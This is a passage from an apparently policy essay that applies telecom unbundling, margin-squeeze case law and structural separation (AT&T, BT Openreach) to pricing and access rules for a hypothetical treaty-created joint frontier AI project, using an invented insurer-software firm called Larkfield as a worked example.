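In *Unbundling the Incumbent*, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) looked more closely at renting loops. They compared thousands of local telephone exchange areas in the United Kingdom between 2005 and 2009, when entrants were putting their own broadband equipment into BT's exchanges. By then Openreach, a separate division of BT, managed the lines. Entrants tended to choose the most promising areas first, so the study had to correct for that choice when comparing areas with and without them.

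In the early years, entry increased the share of households with broadband. This effect disappeared as the market matured, but entry continued to improve quality. Entrants offered faster connections than BT over the same wires. Competition from cable, which had its own network, increased both broadband use and quality. The British entrants could offer faster service because they controlled the equipment at the end of the line, which American companies using the platform did not.

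Competition between separate networks still seems to encourage upgrades better than sharing a network does. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reaches this conclusion in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* and suggests that competition between AI developers could have the same effect. His argument is a reason not to create a joint project. If governments create one anyway, they must choose between sharing its model and having no competition in the products built on it.

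### The ladder of investment

Regulators often defended unbundling as a temporary stage. An entrant could rent at first, then build its own network once it had enough customers to justify the cost. The D.C. Circuit accepted that access could help entrants in this way, though it rejected the FCC's list.

The British economist Martin Cave developed the idea in *Encouraging Infrastructure Competition via the Ladder of Investment* (2006). A broadband company might begin by reselling the incumbent's service, then carry some of the traffic itself, then rent loops and install its own equipment, and finally build its own lines. Each rung requires more investment and gives the entrant more control. Cave knew that an entrant might be content to stay on a lower rung, so he proposed that regulators raise the price of the lower rungs over time, or withdraw them, after announcing the change in advance.

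European regulators adopted the idea. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014), in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, tested it using data from 15 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They found weak evidence that entrants moved up from buying a broadband service to renting loops, but no evidence that renting loops led them to build their own access networks. Building a network was much more expensive than the earlier steps because the entrant had to dig up streets and wire homes.

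The United States withdrew the platform but did not really follow Cave's plan. Entrants didn't know when access would end or how much the rent would rise until the court challenges to the rules were nearly over. Many had little equipment of their own when the 12-month transition began. Moving to rented loops would have required switches, space in hundreds of exchanges, and a hot cut for every customer.

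### Renting without an end date

Larkfield could not reach the top of the ladder, because a treaty would forbid it to train its own frontier model. Regulators could treat low rents for telephone lines and equipment as temporary help for companies that might eventually build their own networks, but a joint project's customers would need access for as long as the ban lasted. Charging them more or withdrawing their access to encourage them to build would only put them out of business.

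The right of access should therefore be permanent, and application businesses shouldn't have to prove "impairment" every few years. The project might cite smaller permitted models as an alternative, as incumbents cited cable. Such alternatives could justify lighter regulation of the project's cheap, basic models, but they shouldn't end access to the frontier model.

The right should also cover new models. By the time the platform ended, the FCC had exempted most new fibre lines to homes from sharing, to encourage incumbents to build them. Entrants could still rent copper loops, but customers increasingly wanted something faster. This problem would arise much sooner with AI. Lawrence notes that telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. If the treaty guaranteed access only to the models available when it was signed, Larkfield's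 right could be nearly worthless within two years.

Breyer's objection to sharing everything applies less to Larkfield than to the telephone companies that rented the platform. He argued in the 1999 case that real competition comes from the parts of a business that companies don't share. Two companies using the same loops and switches had little to compete on except price, marketing and customer service. Larkfield and its rivals could use the same model and still compete on everything they had built around it.

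The middle rungs, which for Larkfield are fine-tuning and a dedicated copy, would therefore matter more than they did in telephony. The British evidence suggests that this deeper access improves quality more than reselling a finished service does. A treaty should name these kinds of access, because the project could otherwise fulfill a promise of "access" by offering only the API.

Breyer's worry about investment would remain. The project would pay for failed training runs as well as successful ones, so a price based only on the successful ones would not recover its costs. The cost of training a model of a given ability also falls quickly, so a TELRIC price, based on the cost of training the same model today, could be well below what the project had spent a year earlier. Governments could cover the difference, but they would then be subsidising Larkfield and its competitors.

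Whatever formula the treaty used, someone outside the project would have to keep applying it. The American system had state commissions to set rents and settle disputes, but its central rule still failed in court three times. A treaty should state clearly who decides which kinds of access the project must sell. It should also guarantee customers an alternative if a rule change ends their access. AT&T could sell itself to SBC when its access ended, but SBC was buying a national network and many business customers, and Larkfield would have neither.

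## How to price access when the supplier also competes

Under TELRIC, an American telephone company could charge entrants only what it would cost to provide a part of the network. Telecom, New Zealand's former state monopoly, also wanted its competitors to pay for the profit it would lose to them, and in 1994 the country's highest court allowed this. A joint project that sold its own claims software would have to decide whether to charge Larkfield for lost profit too. The New Zealand rule would keep Larkfield in business as long as it was more efficient than the project, but insurers would go on paying the project's monopoly profit. European law stops a dominant supplier from charging more than that rule allows, though American law usually doesn't.

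### Five dollars or eight

Suppose the project spends $60 billion a year on training and other fixed costs and supplies 20 quadrillion tokens. Its fixed costs are then $3 per million tokens. Running the model costs another $2, so an access price of $5 just covers its costs. These costs include a normal return on investment, so a company that breaks even can stay in business.

The project's own claims software sells for $12 per million tokens used. Its downstream costs (hosting, support, sales and software development) are $4 of its $9 total cost, which leaves a profit of $3.

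If an insurer switches from the project to Larkfield, the project loses $12 in revenue and saves $4 in downstream costs. Under the efficient component-pricing rule, devised by the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig, Larkfield would pay the project the difference of $8, which covers the $5 cost of the model and the $3 of lost profit. The project then earns the same amount whichever company serves the insurer.

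The table shows what three competitors would have left from a $12 sale. Penbury is another invented company.

| Competitor | Downstream costs | Access at $5 | Access at $8 | Access at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $3 | $4 | $1 | $0 |
| A company as efficient as the project | $4 | $3 | $0 | −$1 |
| Penbury | $5 | $2 | −$1 | −$2 |

At an access price of $8 per million tokens, Penbury fails, and arguably it should, because serving an insurer through Penbury costs $10 in total and the project can do it for $9. An access price of $9 is a margin squeeze, because even a company as efficient as the project loses $1 per million tokens.

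The project could reach $9 while claiming to follow the rule, because the result depends on how much it saves by losing a customer. If $1 of its downstream costs is software development that it would pay for anyway, it could say that it saves only $3. But Larkfield has to pay its developers too, so a regulator should count the whole $4.

If access costs $5, Penbury can enter the market, but it may not last. The project would gain by winning customers back at any retail price above $9. If competition brought the retail price down to $9.50, Penbury would lose 50 cents and Larkfield would still make $1.50. With access at $8, retail prices could not fall nearly as far. Larkfield would need to charge at least $11, and the project would have no reason to charge less than $12, because at that price it would earn just as much by selling access to Larkfield.

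### Telecom gets its lost profit

Clear Communications wanted to compete with Telecom in local calls, and its customers needed to reach people on Telecom's network. New Zealand had no telecoms regulator to set the charge for connecting them. The companies therefore fought over section 36 of the Commerce Act, which barred a dominant company from using its position to keep competitors out.

The High Court accepted the Baumol-Willig rule in 1992. The Court of Appeal rejected it a year later because it might make Clear pay for Telecom's monopoly profits. The Court of Appeal would have let Telecom charge for the extra cost of the connection, a share of the network's common costs and a reasonable return on capital. In 1994 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, ruled for Telecom.

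*The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors* (Baumol and Sidak, 1995) quotes the judges' reasons. They held that a company does not use its dominance if it charges what it would charge in a perfectly contestable market, which competitors can enter and leave without losing their investment. They also thought monopoly profit in the charge would not distort competition between Telecom and Clear, because customers of both would pay it. They expected competition from Clear to eventually eliminate that profit. If it didn't, the government could control prices under another part of the Act.

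The judges were right that the rule lets the more efficient company win. Larkfield can serve an insurer at a total cost of $8, including the model, so it can undercut the project. But the judges were too optimistic about the monopoly profit. Larkfield can't charge less than $11, because $3 of its access price is the project's profit. Robin Cooke, president of the Court of Appeal, had warned that Telecom might keep its high price and leave the retail market to Clear.

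Baumol and Sidak agree that the rule is not enough by itself and would combine it with a limit on retail prices that removes monopoly profit. If a regulator held the price of the project's claims software to its $9 cost, the Baumol-Willig price would be $9 minus $4, or $5, the same as the cost-based price. The two methods differ in this example only because the project charges insurers $3 above cost.

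They also suggest the threat of regulation might be enough. Telecom told the Privy Council that it should not try to recover monopoly profits from Clear, since the government could take them away. That threat would be less convincing against a joint project, because the governments threatening to regulate would own it and share its profits.

New Zealand's government didn't like the result. It introduced telecoms regulation in 2001 and prohibited use of the rule, according to *Price Squeezes in New Zealand Competition Law* (Scott, 2021). By then, Telecom and Clear had signed an agreement that didn't use the rule.

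### Paying more for a part than for the whole

Telecom was soon in court again, over high-speed data connections. Its competitors had their own lines between some cities but rented the links to customers' premises from Telecom. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Telecom Corporation of New Zealand Limited v Commerce Commission* (2012) describes how Telecom offered competitors 15% to 30% off its list prices. In February 1999 Telecom began offering its largest customers much lower retail prices, but it did not finish revising what competitors paid until August. Even then, renting the links at both ends often cost a competitor more than Telecom charged its own customers for the whole connection.

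The court found that Telecom had broken section 36, and in a separate judgment the High Court ordered it to pay $12 million. Larkfield could have the same problem with a discount from a list price. If the project offers it 15% off the $12 retail price, Larkfield pays $10.20 and has $1.80 left to cover $3 of downstream costs. To protect a company as efficient as the project, the discount would have to be at least a third and apply to the price insurers actually pay, not to an old list price.

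Pricing access was harder when a competitor built one link and rented the others. Under the Baumol-Willig rule, Telecom could spread its entire lost profit over the links it still rented out. The High Court accepted this, but the Court of Appeal did not, because it thought the competitor would save too little on rent to pay the fixed costs of its own link.

This would matter to Larkfield if it ran a fifth of its tokens on its own small model. The project would still lose the whole $12 sale, but would save $4 in downstream costs and 40 cents in running costs. It could therefore charge $7.60 for the remaining 800,000 tokens, or $9.50 per million, so Larkfield would save only 40 cents by doing a fifth of the work itself. The Court of Appeal would have let Telecom recover only a proportionate share of its lost profit. On that basis Larkfield would pay $6.40 and save $1.60, which might well cover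 the cost of the small model.

Scott thinks the court misread the High Court's figures, which he believes already included fixed costs. He still approves of the outcome because he thinks margin squeezes are worth prohibiting. The Court of Appeal's approach is better for application businesses that send easy work to cheaper models.

### Deutsche Telekom and its own costs

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's dominant telephone company, had to rent its local lines to competitors at a price set by the national regulator, which also capped its retail prices. It charged competitors more for access to the lines than it charged its own customers for service, according to Whittemore's case summary, *Deutsche Telekom AG v. Commission*. In 2003, the European Commission ruled this an abuse and fined the company €12.6 million.

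An EU court upheld the decision in 2008. According to *Margin Squeeze in Regulated Industries*, the court endorsed a definition under which a margin squeeze exists if retail prices are below wholesale prices, or exceed them by too little to cover the dominant company's own costs of providing the retail service. The court's press release, *Uitspraak Gerecht van Eerste Aanleg in de zaak Deutsche Telekom*, adds that competitors could not have viably entered the market using any other network in Germany.

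In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union approved a test of whether Deutsche Telekom could have served its retail customers without a loss if it had paid the wholesale prices it charged competitors. The test uses the dominant company's costs rather than its competitors', so the company can check its prices before it sets them.

The joint project would fail this test with access at $9 and pass at $8. The European limit therefore equals the Baumol-Willig price, although the project would have no right to charge that much if a treaty set a lower price. The project could also pass the test by keeping access at $9 and raising its retail price to $13, which would satisfy Larkfield but make every insurer pay more.

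A treaty should require the project to pass the test separately for each product. In the German case, the Commission compared the wholesale price with a weighted average of retail prices for analogue, ISDN and ADSL lines. An average made sense there because a competitor could use the same rented line for any of them. But Larkfield sells only claims software, so a generous margin on the project's coding tools would not help it.

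Deutsche Telekom argued that it had followed the regulator's decisions. The courts replied that it could have raised some retail prices within the overall cap, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert ECJ Affirms Judgment Against Deutsche Telecom in Margin Squeeze Case* (2010). The European Commission (2010) concluded from the case that a national regulator's approval doesn't exempt a dominant company from competition law.

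The barrister O'Donoghue finds this unfair to Deutsche Telekom. He argues that there would almost certainly have been no violation if Germany had met its legal duty to bring the wholesale and retail prices fully into line. He may be right about who was to blame, but the competitors still could not make a profit. Whoever sets the joint project's access price should therefore also have the power to review its prices for finished products.

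Larkfield might be able to complain of a margin squeeze in Europe without first having a right to access. In *TeliaSonera*, a 2011 Swedish case, the Court of Justice held that a margin squeeze can be an abuse even when the supplier has no regulatory duty to sell.

### linkLine and the freedom to squeeze

American law is very different. Four small internet providers in California rented lines from AT&T, formerly SBC, and competed with it to sell broadband. They sued in 2003, claiming that AT&T charged them too much for the lines and its own customers too little for broadband.

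In *linkLine*, decided in February 2009, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against internet providers that bought network access from AT&T and competed with it for retail customers. It reasoned that antitrust law did not require AT&T to supply them at all, so AT&T could also charge them a price they didn't like. AT&T's low retail prices would be illegal only if they were predatory, which requires a plaintiff to show that the company sold below cost and had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later. In the Court's view, combining a lawful wholesale price with a lawful retail price did not violate antitrust law.

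The Court also thought judges would be bad at policing margins, because they would have to monitor two changing prices and decide what gap between them was fair, without a regulator's staff. Some outside groups proposed testing whether AT&T could have made a profit at its retail prices if it had paid its own wholesale prices, which is essentially the European test. The Court rejected this test as having no basis in American antitrust law, whether or not judges could apply it.

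AT&T did have a duty to supply the lines, but it came from the FCC. As a condition of AT&T's merger with BellSouth, the FCC had barred it from charging other providers more for the lines than it charged its own retail customers for broadband. A treaty with the same condition would give Larkfield little protection, because the project could charge it $12 for access and sell finished software for $12.

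Justice Breyer and three colleagues agreed that the providers' original claim failed, but for a narrower reason. AT&T was a regulated company, so the providers could have asked the regulator to lower the wholesale price.

The majority's reasoning makes sense if a monopolist is free to refuse to sell. It would be strange to punish AT&T for charging a high price when it could legally have refused to sell at all. But the Court doubted that AT&T had a monopoly, because cable and wireless companies also sold broadband. A joint project would have no such competitors at the frontier, so the case for a duty to deal would be stronger, and a squeeze claim could follow from that duty. Kennedy (2020), in *Squeezing linkLine*, criticises the Court for applying a predatory-pricing test that doesn't suit margin squeezes and says the ruling has confused lower courts.

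### Taking the profit once

Economists associated with the University of Chicago have a more basic objection to squeeze claims. They argue that a monopolist can take its profit through the price of the input, so it gains nothing from driving efficient companies out of the market that uses it.

When the project serves an insurer itself, it earns $12 and spends $4 downstream and $2 running the model, which leaves $6 towards fixed costs and profit. If it sells Larkfield access for $8.90 instead, it has $6.90 left after running costs, and Larkfield still makes 10 cents. The project would therefore lose 90 cents by shutting Larkfield out. It would exclude only companies that serve insurers less efficiently than it does, and insurers would be no worse off without them.

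Insurers might even be better off with a single company. Scott explains that if Larkfield had its own monopoly in claims software, it would add its profit margin on top of the project's. One company selling both would charge less than two monopolists in a row, because it would account for the sales lost to each extra margin.

The argument holds only if the project is free to set its access price. Suppose the treaty fixes access at $5 per million tokens. After running costs, the project has $3 left when Larkfield serves an insurer and $6 when it serves the insurer itself. It therefore gains $3 by taking Larkfield's customers, even though Larkfield is more efficient. Since it can't raise the price, its best options for taking them are to give Larkfield slow service, late releases and small usage limits. A fair access price therefore makes the non-discrimination rule more important.

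The project would also have to know what each customer could afford. Access at $8.90 suits Larkfield but shuts out anyone whose downstream costs exceed $3.10. And the argument depends on the retail price staying at $12. In Hovenkamp's example, the price fell once a second company could sell, so the monopolist did better by refusing access.

A monopolist may also want to stop its customers from becoming competitors in its main market. Scott notes that a squeeze can do this by forcing a newcomer to enter both markets at once. AI developers already have reason to worry about this, since Cursor went from buying access to Claude to training its own models. The treaty would remove much of the danger by banning other frontier models, but the project might still want to keep Larkfield from moving work to smaller models.

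### Other ways to set the bill

The $5 price depends on a forecast that customers will use 20 quadrillion tokens. If they use 10 quadrillion, the fixed costs come to $6 per million tokens and the access price to $8. If they use 40 quadrillion, the access price falls to $3.50.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes other difficulties with regulating the price of AI models. A regulator may not know the developer's real costs, and the developer has little reason to reduce them if customers pay whatever it spends. A generous rate of return can encourage too much investment, while political pressure for low prices can lead to too little investment or worse quality. AI costs also change quickly. The treaty could reduce some of these problems by resetting the price once a year and refunding customers if the project had collected too much.

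A uniform tariff, in which every customer pays the same price, would be easier to check. Intelsat charged its users uniform rates for satellite capacity. But equal prices protect competitors only if the project's own product also has to cover its costs at that price. A uniform price of $9 would still squeeze Larkfield, because the project's software division could also pay $9 and report a loss of $1 per million tokens while the project as a whole made $3.

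Volume discounts are fair when large orders are cheaper to serve. Suppose the project charges $8 for the first 100 billion tokens a month and $5 after that. A company that uses 200 billion pays an average of $6.50, and one that uses a trillion pays $5.30. The larger company's $1.20 advantage is more than the difference in downstream costs between Larkfield and the project. If the larger company is the project's contractor, the discount could do the same damage as a squeeze. The project should have to show that each discount reflects a saving in the cost of supply.

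The supplier could also recover its fixed costs through a membership fee and charge only the $2 running cost for tokens. That would encourage companies to use the model whenever it was worth more than it cost to run. But if 1,000 companies split the $60 billion in fixed costs equally, each would owe $60 million, which most start-ups couldn't pay.

A revenue share would adjust when retail prices changed. If Larkfield paid two-thirds of its revenue, it would owe $8 on a $12 sale and $6 on a $9 sale, which would leave it $3, just enough to break even. But Larkfield would also pay the project for work the model didn't do. If it added $3 of checking by experienced adjusters and charged $15, its bill would rise by $2 even though it used no more tokens. Vipra and Korinek point out that Amazon takes commissions of 30% from sellers it also competes with. The project would have to inspect Larkfield's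 accounts to collect its share, so it would learn which products were doing well.

Member governments might want to make money from the access price. A levy of $2 per million tokens would raise $40 billion a year if usage didn't fall. It would in effect be a tax on AI, and companies in countries outside the project would pay it without having a vote. If the project charged the levy only on outside access, a company as efficient as the project would have total costs of $11, while the project's own product would still cost $9. The project could then sell at $10 and take the market. Governments that want the revenue should charge the levy on every token, including those the project uses in its own products, and require the project's retail prices to cover it.

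Larkfield would do best with a cost-based price, a ban on unjustified discounts, and a test of the project's margin on each product. The Baumol-Willig price would be a tolerable upper limit, but a poor target for a project that governments had protected from competition.

### When there aren't enough tokens

A price of $5 doesn't help a company that can't buy the tokens. In *linkLine*, the Supreme Court observed that AT&T could have squeezed its competitors just as effectively with poor service as with high prices, and saw this as a reason to treat the two alike and allow both. By the same reasoning, a treaty that regulates price should also regulate service.

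Suppose customers want 20 quadrillion tokens in a year, but a chip shortage limits the project to supplying 16 quadrillion. Its own products need 8 quadrillion and outside companies need 12. If the project serves itself first, outsiders get 8 quadrillion, or two-thirds of what they need. If it cuts everyone's allocation by the same percentage, its own products get 6.4 quadrillion and outsiders get 9.6 quadrillion, or 80% of what they need.

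With access at $5, the project makes $3 more on each million tokens it uses in its own products than on those it sells, so serving itself first would earn it an extra $4.8 billion. With access at $8, it would gain nothing by serving itself first, which is the best argument for the Baumol-Willig price. But insurers would pay the higher price all year to prevent a problem that might last a few months. A rule for sharing capacity would cost them less.

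An equal percentage cut is simple, but the project has to choose a baseline. If it uses customers' requests, they will ask for more than they need. If it uses last year's consumption, a company that has doubled in size will suffer much more than one that hasn't grown. A rolling average over the past three months would reduce both problems, and the project could hold back perhaps 5% of its capacity for new customers.

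An auction would send tokens to the companies willing to pay most for them. That works badly when the seller also bids, because the project would be paying itself and could outbid Larkfield for every token at no real cost. The project's own products should therefore get a fixed share and stay out of the auction. The project should also return to customers any auction revenue above the normal access price. Otherwise, it would profit from a shortage and have less reason to buy more chips.

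Long contracts are another way to share capacity. Vipra and Korinek note that exclusive deals with cloud companies helped AI developers through a shortage of servers in 2023, but such deals leave less for everyone else. Larkfield would want to reserve enough capacity for its ordinary claims and buy more after a storm, when thousands of people claim at once. Its competitors would want extra capacity in the same week, so the project should limit how much any one company, including its contractor, can reserve.

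Larkfield could check old claims for fraud overnight, but a customer with a flooded kitchen needs an answer that day. Charging less for requests that the project may delay by up to 24 hours would free capacity at busy times without anyone judging whose business matters most. Hospitals and emergency services might still need priority, and the treaty should name them in advance.

Access to new models would probably be scarcest in their first weeks. Before it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave a few companies early access, including the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Vipra and Korinek report that this led to accusations of cronyism. The joint project could avoid such accusations by giving every approved customer, including its own software teams, a small allowance on the first day and, as more chips became available, increasing everyone's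 allowance at the same rate.

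## Separating the network from the services in the Bell System and BT

If access is priced at $5 per million tokens, a joint project that sold its own claims software would earn $3 more by winning an insurer from Larkfield than by supplying Larkfield. Rules on service, timing and data are meant to stop the project from acting on that motive. Structural separation removes the motive by keeping the project out of finished products. American regulators spent decades policing the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, and slowly opened part of its market to competition. The 1984 break-up opened much more. Britain let BT keep its network but made it treat competitors like its own retail business, then had to strengthen the arrangement 12 years later. Both cases support removing the motive, though both countries still needed rules.

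### The ban on attachments

According to Lawrence, the Bell System had more than 85% of local telephone service and, through its subsidiary Western Electric, 82% of the equipment market. It protected the equipment business by forbidding customers to attach anything to the network unless a telephone company had supplied it.

AT&T's rule even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece. In 1956 a federal appeal court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T changed the rule but still banned devices that connected its network to other systems.

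One of these was Thomas Carter's Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. An operator put the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched the radio to transmit whenever the telephone caller spoke. Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. During that time, telephone companies warned customers that they risked penalties for using one. Carter sued AT&T, and the court sent the case to the FCC.

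The FCC ruled for Carter in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, written by Commissioner Johnson (1968). AT&T's two main arguments were that it should control every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that AT&T could still ban harmful devices, set reasonable technical standards and revise them when it improved the network, and that manufacturers would have to keep up. The FCC struck down the whole rule instead of exempting only the Carterfone, so that other manufacturers would not each have to bring a case.

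A joint project could make both of AT&T's arguments against outside applications. The FCC's answer, which would suit Larkfield, would let the project set safety standards for software that used its model but require it to apply them to its own software too.

AT&T's replacement rules, which took effect in January 1969, let customers attach outside equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* recounts that dozens of start-ups saw a chance to sell modems, though the struggle for open competition took years longer. The FCC received complaints that AT&T was still banning customers' own signalling equipment, whether or not the equipment did any harm. Evidence at AT&T's later antitrust trial suggested that the protective devices often came late and cost too much, and that AT&T did not require them for identical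 equipment it sold itself. In the late 1970s the FCC let manufacturers certify their equipment instead of using the devices. AT&T could not prove at the trial that certification had harmed the network.

It took about 20 years to get from the Hush-A-Phone ruling to a workable right of attachment, but the right was still worth having. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and that a standard telephone jack eventually let anyone build for the network. Open access also helped the answering machine, mainly by getting it sold, though Lawrence credits the change with the invention itself. A Bell engineer had built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it feared that people would telephone less if they thought someone might record them.

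### AT&T gives up its local networks

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out equipment makers and long-distance companies such as MCI. The two sides settled in January 1982, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984 (Congressional Research Service, 1984).

Harold Greene, the judge who approved the settlement, also considered leaving AT&T whole and giving it a detailed set of rules, but he thought this would fail. AT&T had tended to move from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators and courts blocked each one, so nobody could write rules that were both specific and complete. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T had testified that the FCC had never been able to control it. Court-appointed supervisors would have needed a vast staff, and Greene saw no reason to expect them to do better than the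 FCC.

The *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) required AT&T to move its local networks into separate companies and give the shares in them to its own shareholders. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies were grouped into seven regional companies, which could not sell long-distance service, make equipment or offer information services.

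A regional company therefore gained nothing by giving MCI a worse connection than AT&T. The decree still required it to offer all long-distance companies access of the same type, quality and price. The decree also banned favouritism towards AT&T in buying equipment, sharing technical information and planning new facilities. These rules were much easier to enforce because the regional companies no longer profited from breaking them.

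Lawrence notes that the local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% four years later. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because the Canadian company Northern Telecom was already selling good digital switches. But evidence at the trial suggested that AT&T had made its local companies buy from Western Electric even when other manufacturers' equipment was better or cheaper. Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants.

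### Patents before and after

Many people had feared that a break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) studied how the break-up affected innovation. They identified 232 fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared patenting by American inventors in those fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell had been less active.

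Patenting in the two groups followed almost the same trend until 1981. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and 63% of it came from companies that already held patents. Evidently many potential competitors had the skills but had lacked a way to reach customers.

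Telecoms companies outside the Bell System also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to 6%, which suggests that the increase in patents wasn't just companies protecting more of what they already had. The effect on patenting falls only to 16% when software and data patents, which other legal changes might have encouraged, are left out.

To estimate the effect on Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a benchmark from the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the benchmark, a fall of 24%. In a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more of the most heavily cited patents each year. The 24% fall may be an overestimate because IBM made up 49% of the benchmark. The government dropped an antitrust case against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement, which may have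 encouraged IBM to patent more.

The study can't show how much of the benefit came from removing AT&T's motive, because the decree also imposed equal access and freed AT&T to enter the computer business. In an earlier settlement, in 1956, AT&T agreed to license its patents for free but remained a single company. Lawrence cites research showing that the settlement increased innovation in other industries but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors off its network.

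### Services that fell on the wrong side of the line

Separation also kept useful services off the market. In the late 1970s AT&T proposed voice messaging, which stores callers' messages in the network. According to Hausman (1997), the FCC delayed its decision, then refused to let the local companies offer the service as part of their telephone business, and changed its mind only in 1986. By then the decree barred the regional companies from information services, and Greene did not let them offer voice messaging until 1988.

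The economist Eli Noam, in *The AT&T Settlement, Local Operating Companies*, considered this strict containment the settlement's main flaw, even for a policy meant to promote competition. The decree did let a regional company enter a forbidden market if it showed "no substantial possibility" of using its monopoly to impede competition there. The appeals judge Williams recalled in 1993 that the Justice Department had also promised to report every three years on whether the restrictions were still necessary.

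The regional companies and others used these openings immediately, and in 1987 Greene was already considering motions that together sought to remove every restriction. The decree also drew some awkward lines between permitted and prohibited business. Hausman, Leonard and Sidak explain in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* that a regional company could carry a short long-distance call within one zone but not a longer one into the next. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree.

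### BT keeps Openreach

Britain tried to get the benefits of separation without a break-up. BT, the former state monopoly, owned most of the country's telephone lines and also sold telephone and broadband service. In September 2005, to avoid a full competition inquiry, it gave the regulator, Ofcom, a long list of legally binding promises known as undertakings. BT put its local network into a new division, Openreach, with its own management and bonus scheme.

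The central promise was equivalence of inputs. BT's retail business had to buy the same products from Openreach as its competitors did, at the same price, through the same ordering systems and on the same timetable. If the ordering system failed, it failed for BT's own salespeople too, so BT had a reason to fix it. This protects competitors better than giving them a separate service and auditing whether it matches BT's.

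Competitors rented about 200,000 lines at the end of 2005 and more than five million three years later. Lower rents also helped, so equivalence wasn't the only cause of the increase.

Equivalence had two weaknesses. First, it didn't prevent high prices. BT's retail business paid its rent to another part of BT, so a high rent hurt only competitors, and Ofcom still had to control prices. Second, equivalence covered only the products Openreach already sold, while BT's board decided how much Openreach could invest and in what. Ofcom reviewed the arrangement in 2016 and concluded that BT could still favour its retail business in those decisions and that Openreach didn't consult its other customers enough. At the time, only about 2% of British homes and businesses could get a fibre line all the way to the building.

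Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone, which depended on Openreach, wanted a complete break-up. Ofcom chose legal separation, which it expected to be quicker and less disruptive, and BT agreed in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own staff and a board on which most directors were independent of BT. It could discuss investment plans with BT's competitors in confidence. But BT still owned it and controlled its overall budget.

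That same month, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach, despite eight years of equivalence, had wrongly cut the compensation it owed competitors for late installations in 2013 and 2014.

Ofcom's later reviews found that Openreach had become more independent and consulted its customers more, though Ofcom kept a close watch on BT's influence over Openreach's plans. Openreach raised its full-fibre target from 3 million premises by 2020 to 25 million by the end of 2026. Legal separation was probably only part of the reason, since new rival networks and more generous pricing rules also encouraged Openreach to build.

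A treaty could easily copy equivalence of inputs. The project's claims software would use the same API as Larkfield's, with the same usage limits, and would get each new model on the same day. But the project's product team could influence what the next model was good at. If the project trained that model on the tasks its own software found hardest, Larkfield would be at a disadvantage even though it received the model on equal terms. Larkfield would need a confidential way to tell the project what it wanted from the next model, and people with no stake in the project's products would have to make the decisions about training.

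### A project that only pre-trains

A cleaner solution is to bar the project from having any products. In the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's article on a single Western AI project, Davidson expanded on the idea that the project should do little except pre-training, the first stage of making a model. In this version, the project would also test its models for catastrophic risks, while more than five private companies would fine-tune the models, build software around them, sell API access and check them for particular uses.

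Larkfield used to train its own model, so it might qualify as one of these companies. If not, it could buy from any of them. If its supplier launched its own claims software, Larkfield could switch to another supplier, much as Windsurf could turn to Gemini.

A model that has only been pre-trained is good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions, so turning it into a product takes much more training. The project would have to give companies the weights or let them retrain the model on secure computers. It would also have to supply the software to run the model, the model's test results, and enough information about the training data for companies to know what it didn't cover.

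They would also need permission to use a great deal of computing power. Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. If a company used the same proportion on a base model that had taken 10^27 FLOP, its own training would take nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP, far above the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Davidson's version would restrict only pre-training, but the boundary is blurred, since Cursor's own training of Kimi began with more pre-training. With enough data and chips, a company could produce a new frontier model in much the same way. The treaty would have to limit how much of this training a company could do.

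Davidson would ban the project from all other activities and monitor it closely. He and Hadshar also suggest limiting a project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Contrary to Davidson's argument, a pre-training project could charge monopoly prices, because it would be the only seller of base models. It would therefore still need a limit on what it charges the companies.

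The project would also be less bare than its name suggests, because Davidson would let it turn its models into AI agents for its own research. It would therefore own some of the world's best programming agents but be forbidden to sell them, and member governments might find it hard to resist selling them when they wanted revenue. Davidson and Hadshar themselves ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its restrictions once it had enough power, and say they have seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough.

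### More copies to guard

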